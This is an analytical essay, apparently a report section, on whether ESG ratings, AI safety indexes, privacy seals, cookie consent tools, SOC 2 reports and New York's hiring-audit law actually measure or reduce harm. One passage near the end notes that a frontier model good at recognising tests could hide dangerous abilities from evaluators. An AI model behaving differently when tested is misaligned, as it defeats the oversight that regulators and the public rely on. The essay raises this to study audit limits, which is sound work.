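| Weight pollution at 75% and workers at 25% | 75 | Weight |

Berg and colleagues did something similar with the real raters. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each rater's overall scores, with 79% to 99% accuracy. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%.

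An investor who dislikes a rater's priorities can choose different weights, but this would remove very little of the disagreement between raters. Agreeing on scope would help more, but it would mean dropping most categories, because the six raters had only ten of the 64 in common. Three had no indicator for tax, for example. Even then, raters would still disagree because they measure the same category differently. One might judge labour practices by how many employees leave, and another by how many sue. A company that pays well but fires people illegally could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

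How the disagreement divides among scope, measurement and weight depends partly on how the researchers drew their categories. For example, they put everything about supply chains into one broad category because the raters' indicators had no narrower subject in common. Some of the disagreement they attribute to measurement could therefore come from raters looking at different parts of a supply chain. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. But they got consistent results using a standards body's separate list of 26 categories, so the finding that weight plays a small role seems fairly solid.

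They also found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores in others from the same rater. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they controlled for company and category. An analyst who admires a company's climate policy may judge its treatment of workers more kindly. If so, investors who see good marks in ten categories have fewer than ten independent reasons to trust the company.

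### The limits of agreement

Credit ratings are far more consistent than ESG ratings. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between different agencies' credit ratings at 99%, and attribute the difference partly to creditworthiness being more clearly defined, as the probability that a borrower will default. Financial reporting standards have also had a century to converge, while companies have broad discretion over what to publish about ESG.

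But raters can agree closely and still be wrong. The major credit agencies gave top grades to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed before and during the 2008 financial crisis. Similarly, if six AI auditors scored companies by whether each company had a red-team report, their scores would match almost perfectly but wouldn't reflect what the red teams found.

The main advantage of credit ratings is that people can check them against later defaults. If the borrowers an agency rates safest default as often as those it rates riskiest, anyone can see that its grades are useless. This makes a credit rating a measure of risk. For most ESG scores, no single event would show that the rater was wrong, so researchers have to pick an outcome, such as fines or emissions, and test whether the scores predict it.

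### Fines, emissions and stock returns

The results are mixed. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared KLD's environmental scores for large US companies with their pollution and regulatory violations. KLD listed "concerns" and "strengths" separately. Its concerns summarised companies' past environmental records fairly well and had some success in predicting later harm. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and commit slightly more violations, and the differences were statistically significant.

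KLD's strengths did not predict either outcome, probably because they included things like recycling and environmental management systems, while its concerns covered matters such as regulatory penalties and substantial emissions. A long record of fines shows how a company has behaved, but KLD could not tell from a new management system whether it would reduce pollution. Red-team findings are closer to KLD's concerns, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is closer to its strengths.

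*Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal, 2022) was less favourable. It compared US ESG mutual funds with other funds run by the same managers in the same years, from 2010 to 2018. The companies in the ESG funds had worse records of complying with labour and environmental law. ESG scores were correlated with how much companies voluntarily disclosed, but not with their compliance records or their actual carbon emissions. Recorded violations are an imperfect measure of harm because they depend partly on where inspectors look, but this problem doesn't affect the emissions result in the same way.

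The scores may still be useful to investors. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found a signal in them despite the noise, especially in their relationship with stock returns. But a company's shares can do well while its pollution harms people outside the company.

### What companies do about a bad rating

A rating could also reduce harm by embarrassing companies into behaving better. Chatterji and Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010) followed several hundred US companies and found that those with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The improvement came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those that could improve cheaply. The study measured performance by toxic emissions, so the improvement went beyond publicity.

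The obvious response for such companies was to release less toxic waste, which would lower the reported total. It is less clear what a company should do when raters disagree. In the made-up example, the chemical company could satisfy the first rater only by releasing less solvent, but a good policy document was enough for the second. If investors relied on the second rater, the company would have little reason to pay for a filter. Berg and colleagues warn that mixed signals may lead companies to invest too little in real improvement, and that executives whose bonuses are tied to a rating may pursue one score while neglecting the problems behind it.

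Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in 2022 that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. A longer sustainability report contains more facts that raters can interpret differently. Publishing more evidence lets readers check a rater's reasoning, but it doesn't by itself settle how to score that evidence.

### Europe regulates the raters

The European Union has responded mainly by regulating how raters behave. A regulation adopted in 2024 was set to apply from 2 July 2026. It requires firms that sell ESG ratings in the EU to be authorised and puts them under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority, with lighter requirements for small raters. Raters must publish information about their methods and data, and disclose whether a rating covers financial risk to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. To limit conflicts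 of interest, the regulation also restricts raters from doing certain other business, such as consulting for the companies they rate.

These rules should make it harder to confuse a score for financial resilience with a score for good conduct. But the regulation does not prescribe a method or require raters to show that companies with low scores later do more harm. A rater could therefore comply fully even if its scores were useless for predicting pollution.

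Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising the ratings because this would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could learn to manipulate, and would discourage research into better measures. *Aggregate Confusion* instead suggests harmonising what companies disclose and how raters classify it, so that outsiders can see where two scores differ.

### Two ratings of AI companies

AI companies now receive ratings too. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4 points. Anthropic comes first with 2.66 (C+) and Mistral last with 0.33 (F). SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method and scores twelve companies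 from 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere), with a median of 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 37 indicators in six domains, including test results, incidents, whistleblowing and public policy | 65 criteria, all applied to the published framework |
| Measurement | A panel of seven experts reads files of evidence and gives letter grades | Researchers score the framework's text from 0% to 100% on each criterion |
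| Weight | The six domains count equally, and each expert chooses the weights within them | Each criterion has a fixed weight |

SaferAI's scope is narrower. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0% on its scale means that a framework does not mention a safety principle at all. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match what companies do. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained in July 2025 that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research because it made few solid commitments in its policies.

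The AI Safety Index covers more than documents, but only one of its 37 indicators records serious safety incidents and how the company responded. It is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, which counts for one sixth of the overall score, so it would make up less than 2% of that score if the experts weighted all nine equally. They can give it more weight, and seem to have done so in 2026, when several companies got lower grades because of reported deaths and abusive images. Another four indicators in the domain are scores on public benchmarks, which are well known to be limited guides to real use.

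Other indicators reward companies for cooperating with the rater or supporting a cause. A company can improve its record by answering the institute's own survey, as five of the nine did in 2026, or by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A rater who opposes such a ban could reasonably leave that indicator out, which would be a disagreement about scope.

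### Why Meta came third on one list and last on the other

In July 2025 both organisations rated the same five American and British developers. The table combines SaferAI's totals with grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.64 | C |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.10 | C |
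| Meta | 22% | 1.06 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.76 | D+ |
| xAI | 18% | 1.23 | D+ |

Meta ranked third on SaferAI's list but last of the five on the AI Safety Index, mostly because the Index also graded subjects that SaferAI did not rate. On safety frameworks alone, the Index had Meta tied for third with Google DeepMind and xAI, which fits SaferAI's ranking. On information sharing, one of the subjects SaferAI did not rate, Meta got a D, while Google DeepMind got a B and xAI a C+. Without that domain, Meta and xAI would have been roughly level overall.

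The weight given to each subject also mattered. A Future of Life Institute (2025) table with criteria that match SaferAI's gives Meta 33% and Google 17% for risk identification, which makes up a quarter of the total. If SaferAI's totals are based on these scores, Meta was ahead of Google only because risk identification had such a large weight. Cutting that weight from 25% to below about 14%, and increasing the others in proportion, would have put Google ahead.

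Differences in measurement caused most of the disagreement among ESG raters, but they are hard to detect here because the two organisations do not work independently. The AI Safety Index's experts grade safety frameworks themselves, but they use SaferAI's indicators and draw on evidence that SaferAI supplied. The two organisations' agreement about frameworks is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, since raters who started from separate evidence might have disagreed more.

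This comparison is only an illustration, because it covers five companies, while Berg and colleagues had 924. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.7, but two raters who ranked five companies at random would agree at least that closely about 12% of the time. The comparison also dates from 2025, and Meta has since improved. By July 2026 it had passed xAI in the AI Safety Index and scored 1.32, compared with Google's 2.01. Its safety framework grade was still much closer to Google's than its overall score was, with a C- compared with a C.

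### A better grade for a weaker promise

Anthropic's framework shows that a score can rise even after a company weakens a commitment. The AI Safety Index gave the framework a C in July 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and in July 2026 the framework got a B-. The experts who graded it had noticed the change, and one thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But they also judged the framework the most detailed, and credited its definitions, thresholds and provisions for outside review.

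The higher grade is defensible because the new policy requires more outside assessment. The panel had also changed a little, so a small rise could have other causes. Still, a reader who saw only the grades would think Anthropic had tightened its policy, when it had given up the promise most likely to stop it from training a dangerous model. A single grade can't show that a company gained points for detail and lost some for commitment.

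A company could also raise its SaferAI score substantially by editing its framework. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best practice from every company would score 51%, nearly three times the median. A company at the median could copy those passages into its own framework without running any more tests. The copied text might still change the company's conduct if a law holds the company to it. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

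The ratings might also work by embarrassing companies, as KLD's did. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure", and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation. A test would need a comparison group, such as similar unrated developers, but few frontier developers are unrated. Researchers would also have to adjust for size. For example, a chatbot with a billion users and 20 lawsuits over serious harm has one tenth as many lawsuits per user as one with 10 million users and two lawsuits.

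### When the rated company is the customer

The comparison with ESG fails in one important way, because the company being assessed buys most AI safety services. Investors pay for ESG ratings, so, as Berg and colleagues point out, ESG raters do not face the problem of companies shopping for a favourable rating. The AI Safety Index also avoids this problem, because its experts are volunteers who rate companies whether or not they cooperate.

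A company that buys its own assessment can take advantage of the disagreement that ESG researchers found. If investors had paid the chemical company's two raters, they could have compared the scores of 40 and 75 and asked why they differed. If the company had paid, it would have published only the 75. Disagreement over measurement is therefore probably more dangerous in the market for AI safety than among ESG raters.

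Narrower safety services may do better than the evidence from ESG ratings suggests, however. "ESG performance" covers topics as different as forests and executive pay, while a guardrail against refund fraud can be tested on whether it blocks refund fraud. A test this specific is more like a credit rating, because the buyer will eventually find out whether it was right. The ESG evidence applies more strongly to a certificate for a company's whole AI management system, or to a single grade for its safety.

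## Does compliance tooling protect people? The evidence from privacy

Privacy products resemble AI safety services more closely than ESG ratings do, because the company being assessed usually buys them. Outsiders can also check many of them, for example by using software to count the trackers a website loads, or by signing up and counting the junk mail that follows. Researchers have therefore been able to compare what companies bought with how they then treated people's data.

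### A seal that bad websites wanted more

TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites and let certified sites display a seal. Reputable companies founded it in the 1990s, partly because they preferred private certification to the federal privacy rules that then seemed likely. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct in the United States, endorsed such seals as an alternative to broad regulation. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed.

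Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal told visitors anything. (He is not the Lauren Edelman who studied employment law.) His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular:

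| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and when he allowed for popularity, which suggests it didn't arise only because certified sites were more complicated and had more ways to fail.

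Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts the people it suits least. A famous shop hardly needs a seal, but a site that makes its money selling email addresses could gain a lot from one, so it will apply more often if the check is easy to pass. By his figures, about 1 in 260 untrustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with 1 in 590 trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

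The share of untrustworthy members seems to have grown as TRUSTe did. By Edelman's measure, none of its 28 members was untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These shares are rough because he judged past members by their later behaviour. They fit his theory that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and less reputable sites could then buy the seal to benefit from it.

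TRUSTe responded to the study by saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme would err the other way. This objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules did not forbid sites from sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But a visitor who saw a "trust" seal would probably have expected protection from spyware. The study shows that the seal was a bad way to pick a safe site, but not that certification made any site worse.

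The Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations, issued the BBBOnLine seal and required applicants to belong to a local branch and meet about three dozen rules. Three of the 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the usual rate. Chance alone would produce a result that good about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that stricter certification worked. However, applicants faced delays, and few sites joined. The Bureau eventually closed the programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe's easier seal survived.

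### A thousand missed reviews

TRUSTe also promised to recertify every member each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. According to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company said the missed reviews were under 10% of those due and that all involved clients on multiyear contracts, most of whom it had reviewed every other year.

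The FTC's case was about procedure too. Its final order in 2015 barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process but did not set a stricter standard for the websites. TRUSTe could have obeyed by reviewing every site on time against the same rules. Those reviews might not have changed much, because Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything.

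### Buying a cookie banner

European law requires websites to get visitors' consent before storing or reading tracking cookies, small files that help advertisers follow people between sites. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightened the definition of consent in 2018 and raised the possible fines. Many websites responded by installing a consent platform, ready-made software that shows a banner, records the visitor's choice and passes it to advertisers.

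Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined 680 of Britain's 10,000 most popular websites, each of which used one of the five leading consent platforms. They took three conditions as the legal minimum. Visitors had to consent through a clear action such as clicking a button, rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent.

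The platforms' customers could set up the same product legally or illegally. Four of the five vendors had at least one customer whose banner passed, so their software could produce a legal banner. But some set-up menus offered implied consent for European visitors, which the law did not allow.

The researchers also tested whether these details affected visitors' choices by giving 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent banners of different designs to the websites they visited. Moving the reject button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding more detailed choices to that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The participants were mostly young and well educated, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, describes experiments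 on over 80,000 users in which highlighting and pre-selecting options also had large effects. A procedural rule about where to put the reject button can therefore change what people agree to.

### Fifteen per cent or fifty

Newer studies give very different pass rates. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) covered 254,148 websites in 31 countries. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to replay old versions of sites in 30 countries. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) is based on website visits made from Britain in May 2026.

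| Study | Sites with a banner | What counted as a pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 680 | Clear action, equally easy rejection, nothing pre-ticked | 11.8% |
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 169,901 | Equally prominent accept and reject buttons, detailed choices, nothing pre-ticked | 15% |
| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 | Options to accept and to reject | 31% in 2024 |
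| Clarke and Mehrnezhad | 1,058 | A direct reject button, no less prominent than the accept button | 50% |

Most of the rise in the last column could come from differences in the tests and the samples. Only Dimova and colleagues followed the same websites over time. They found a real improvement, with the share offering a way to reject rising from 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024.

The researchers disagree about the cause. Dimova and colleagues credit regulators and website owners more than vendors. Reject buttons tended to be more common in countries whose regulators had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62) and in countries with more enforcement cases (0.42). At the end of 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for leaving the reject button off the first screen. Reject buttons then spread in France in two waves, one soon after the decision and one after Google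 announced a new design. CNIL's earlier written recommendation had no such effect. One of the researchers works for CNIL, but the French figures come from archived pages that others could replay.

Nouwens and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that guidance or fines had affected compliance, while the choice of consent platform accounted for 18% of the variation. Fines may still have had an effect that a comparison of countries at one moment would miss. When Google changed its banner, it did so across the EU, so a French penalty could improve banners in countries whose regulators had done nothing. Differences between platforms may also reflect the website owners who choose them. In 2024 reject buttons appeared on 55% of banners from the vendor Cookiebot and 27% of those that owners had built themselves, but owners who worry about the law are probably more likely to pay for Cookiebot.

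A campaign by the privacy group noyb gives a better idea of what makes website owners act. In May 2021 it complained about 500 websites that used OneTrust's platform, and by August 42% had fixed the problem. The owners already had the software and only needed to change its settings.

### What happens after the click

A lawful banner protects someone only if the website does what the banner says. Clarke and Mehrnezhad counted the requests that web pages send to trackers, which are companies that collect data about visitors. Sites with a banner sent an average of 43 such requests before the visitor chose anything, 218 after the visitor accepted, and 44.5 after the visitor declined.

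Rejecting therefore avoids most of the extra tracking that accepting would bring, so the position of the reject button matters. Suppose 1,000 visitors answer a site's banner, and hiding the reject button leads 220 more of them to accept. At about 174 extra requests per visitor, the site would send trackers about 38,000 more requests.

But rejecting did not remove the tracking that had already started, and on 62% of the sites where the researchers successfully clicked "reject", tracker requests rose afterwards. They also cite an earlier study by Bouhoula and colleagues, which found that 65% of European sites with a reject option still set advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal. That study compared what sites declared with what their cookies did, and found that 90% broke at least one rule. Clarke and Mehrnezhad mainly judged the banner's design, so they treat their own figure of 50%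 as a minimum.

Part of the problem is that, in online advertising, a website often sends a visitor's data to other companies with a note saying that the visitor refused tracking, and relies on them to discard the data, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026). The website's records would show a banner, a refusal and a correctly transmitted note, even if a recipient kept the data. Klonick argues in *Ban Cookie Banners* (2025) that banners normalise surveillance instead of preventing it. The tracker counts support a milder criticism, that banners help people who refuse but leave a good deal of tracking in place.

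### A security report in days

Business customers often want proof that a supplier will keep their data safe, and in the United States the usual proof is a SOC 2 report. In this attestation, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls meet published criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

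Suppose a payroll company promises to remove departing employees' access to its systems within a day. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 of the 100 employees who left that year and check when each lost access. If one of them kept access for a week, the report should list the exception. This gives customers useful information about how the company runs its security. But the report doesn't include the probability of a breach, and it covers only the systems the company put in scope. Privacy is an optional category, so a company can get a clean report on security while collecting far more data than it needs.

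Automation could improve this evidence. Software connected to the payroll company's accounts could check all 100 leavers every day, whereas an auditor would check a quarter of them once. The same software can also draft policies and fill in forms, which saves time but produces documents that may not describe what staff actually do. A start-up that needs a report to close a sale has little reason to care whether it is buying better checks or just documents. ComplianceHub points out that the customer who asked for the report may bear the risk if it is wrong.

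Delve, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, offered to do compliance work in days that normally takes six to twelve months, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Investors once valued it at about $300 million. In 2026 an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused it of selling fake compliance. The Hacker News thread *Delve removed from Y Combinator* quotes a summary of the allegations about Delve's SOC 2 reports. Auditors' conclusions were allegedly complete before clients had described their companies, and 493 of 494 leaked reports allegedly had identical text.

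Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker, not a whistleblower. According to Infinity Compliance, the company said in a statement on 4 April that "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations" had prevented it from commenting earlier. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, cut ties. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split.

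The split does not establish that any audit was fake. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, and Sebastian Hills, who reported his comments, described the allegations as still contested. WeMoral reports that a class action followed, which adds allegations but no court finding.

The two claims about the reports are also not equally serious. Auditors use standard criteria and templates, so honest reports can share a lot of wording. A conclusion written before the evidence arrived would be much more serious, because it would not depend on the company's actual security. Investigators could check this by comparing the dates of the draft conclusions and the evidence, and by asking the auditors for records of their tests.

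### The parts of the law that fit in software

Delve's case would be fraud if the allegations are true, but the law professor Ari Waldman is more concerned about honest products. His *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) argues that privacy law is undergoing the legal endogeneity that Lauren Edelman described in employment law. In his account, the compliance staff, engineers and vendors who interpret vague duties such as "privacy by design" often do so with the aim of reducing the company's risk of a lawsuit or investigation. Many of the clearer rules concern process, and software can produce the records they require without making anyone's data safer.

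The GDPR requires a company to give people copies of their data on request, and to collect no more data than it needs. Software can easily log each request, track the deadline and record the reply, but it cannot easily determine whether a torch app needs its users' location. A manager who earns money from location data may not want to ask. The company's dashboard could show that it answered every request on time, without showing whether it needed the location data it collected.

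Waldman's ProMarket article describes a fast-growing industry of privacy compliance tools. A professional association listed 51 privacy technology vendors in 2017 and 192 in a later report. Almost 72% of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, but most products addressed only two or three of the law's many requirements. One company with 13 employees, none of them lawyers, advertised that its technology made it easy to comply with any law about data.

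Waldman draws on interviews, surveys, product demonstrations and marketing material, which are good evidence of what vendors sold and how buyers understood their duties but do not measure what happened to people's data. He accepts that many privacy staff work hard to protect consumers, and that vendors can help start-ups do things they could not do themselves.

The research on cookies supports much of his argument. Websites bought leading consent platforms and still showed illegal banners. Dimova and colleagues note that some vendors also offer tools for "consent optimization". A vendor whose banners get more consent may find it easier to keep clients.

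But regulators have not always accepted a consent banner as proof of consent. CNIL examined where the buttons were on Google's banner and penalised the company, and many other websites later changed their banners. There is also some evidence that the GDPR reduced tracking. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) cite one study that found fewer outside trackers on private companies' websites after the law took effect. They cite another that found consent platforms had reduced tracking, although 90% of the 2,000 sites it examined still used cookies that could identify people. Companies' procedures can therefore shape how a privacy law works without making it ineffective, at least where a regulator is willing to check more than the paperwork.

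### From websites to AI models

AI governance platforms could narrow compliance in the same way. A platform can easily record that a company held a review, but it cannot easily judge whether the company should use AI to screen job applicants at all. If the platform's default template marks the testing requirement as complete once someone uploads any file, hundreds of customers may adopt that standard without choosing it.

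Adverse selection could also affect AI certificates. A company with a poor reputation has more to gain from an easily obtained certificate than one that customers already trust. Researchers could test for this by adapting Edelman's method, asking several hundred certified and uncertified chatbots the same questions and comparing how often each group gives dangerous answers. They would need to compare chatbots that do similar work, since one that gives medical advice has more chances to cause harm than one that books restaurant tables.

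Such a study would be possible because anyone can talk to a public chatbot. Edelman and the cookie researchers could cover thousands of websites because they did not need the owners' permission to examine them. Outsiders usually have no such access to an employer's screening software, and the employer's governance platform may hold the only record of how the software reached a decision.

A dangerous ability in a frontier model is even harder to observe. A researcher can record a tracker request as it leaves a visitor's computer, but a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen may never appear in ordinary conversation. Websites can also behave differently when they detect a researcher's software. The researcher can get around this by switching to an ordinary browser, but it is much harder to disguise a test from a model that is good at recognising tests.

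Visitors to a website cannot see what an advertising company does with their data after receiving it. To check, a regulator has to inspect the company's systems and records, as it would at an AI developer. But the encouraging evidence about cookies comes from what visitors can see. CNIL could see from any browser that Google's first screen had no reject button. By contrast, to learn whether an AI developer had missed a dangerous ability in its model, a regulator would need access to the model and people who knew how to look for that ability.

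## Does making audits compulsory change what they measure?

A law, unlike a pledge, can force a company to admit an auditor. But lawmakers still have to decide what the auditor should find out and what happens to the company if the results are bad. New York City offers the longest record to judge by, because in 2023 it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

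### A ratio with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor measure every year how it treats applicants of different sexes and races. They must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

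The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule".

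An impact ratio can describe what happened to real applicants, so it is closer to a measure of risk than a certificate is. Its reliability still depends on the number of applicants. If the software treated men and women identically, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time with 200 applicants, but almost never with 2,000.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose software advances men twice as often as women meets the audit requirement once it publishes the ratio of 0.5, though other discrimination laws still apply. Publication was supposed to let applicants avoid biased employers and give employers a reason to choose fairer software, but that could work only if applicants found the audits.

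### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York. Students who found no audit had often clicked through about 19 pages. The researchers sampled from a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, so the rate among all employers may be below 5%.

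The study can't show that the other 95% broke the law. Some employers may not use hiring software, or may send notices only to people who apply. Others may have used the wide discretion the law gives them to decide that it doesn't cover them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

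Suppose two shops buy the same hiring software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 50%, an interview 30% and references 20%. The second gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. The first shop needs an audit and the second does not, even if both reject the same applicants. An outsider who finds no audit on the second shop's website can't see these weights, and so can't tell whether the shop needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

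They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such software for New York jobs to comply with the law but still used it elsewhere, so the change did not benefit applicants in other cities.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing two ratios below 0.8, but could not establish why.

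An employer with a bad ratio may save money by hiding it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year. If, for example, publishing a ratio of 0.6 creates a 10% chance of a $5 million discrimination case, the expected cost of publishing is $500,000. If the employer thinks there is a 5% chance that the city will notice the missing audit and impose a full year's fine, the expected cost of not publishing is about $27,000. An employer with a good ratio has no such reason to stay silent, so the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

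### Missing applicants and random numbers

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and collected 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, which is less reassuring than the earlier results. It is compatible with them, though, because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios.

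A more basic problem was that auditors also often did not know the applicants' sex or race. Some of this information was missing from 83% of the audits. In the example above, suppose the software had advanced 45 of the 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and that another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, it would have advanced 45 of 120 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Under the extreme assumption of the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

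The law allows audits to use invented test data instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will be about the same on average for men and women however biased the software is, so the resulting ratio does not measure the software's bias.

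Auditors can also pool data from many employers that use the same software. A bank could publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if its passing score is much higher than the other employers'. Where software scores applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scored above the median, which can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43.

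Most of these audits followed the rules. New York required them to measure outcomes, but the numbers they reported often described another employer's applicants or no real applicants at all. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for most of the people the tools had evaluated.

### What the city missed

A regulator that examined the audits closely might have caught some of these problems. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the city's department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

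The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know whether the law covers the software that assessed them. When the state's auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so applicants who tried to complain might not have got through. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It says it will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate, which would bring it closer to examining the software and not just the web page.

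The law firm DLA Piper advises employers to prepare by keeping organised records, and suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the findings out of court. The firm stands to gain work from that advice. Applicants may also benefit if an employer privately discovers that its software is biased and replaces it, but the public would not learn how biased the software had been.

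### Illinois asks whether the company kept its word

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). The audits of frontier developers can support a fine but need not include any estimate of danger. This is nearly the reverse of New York's approach, which required a number but attached no consequence to it.

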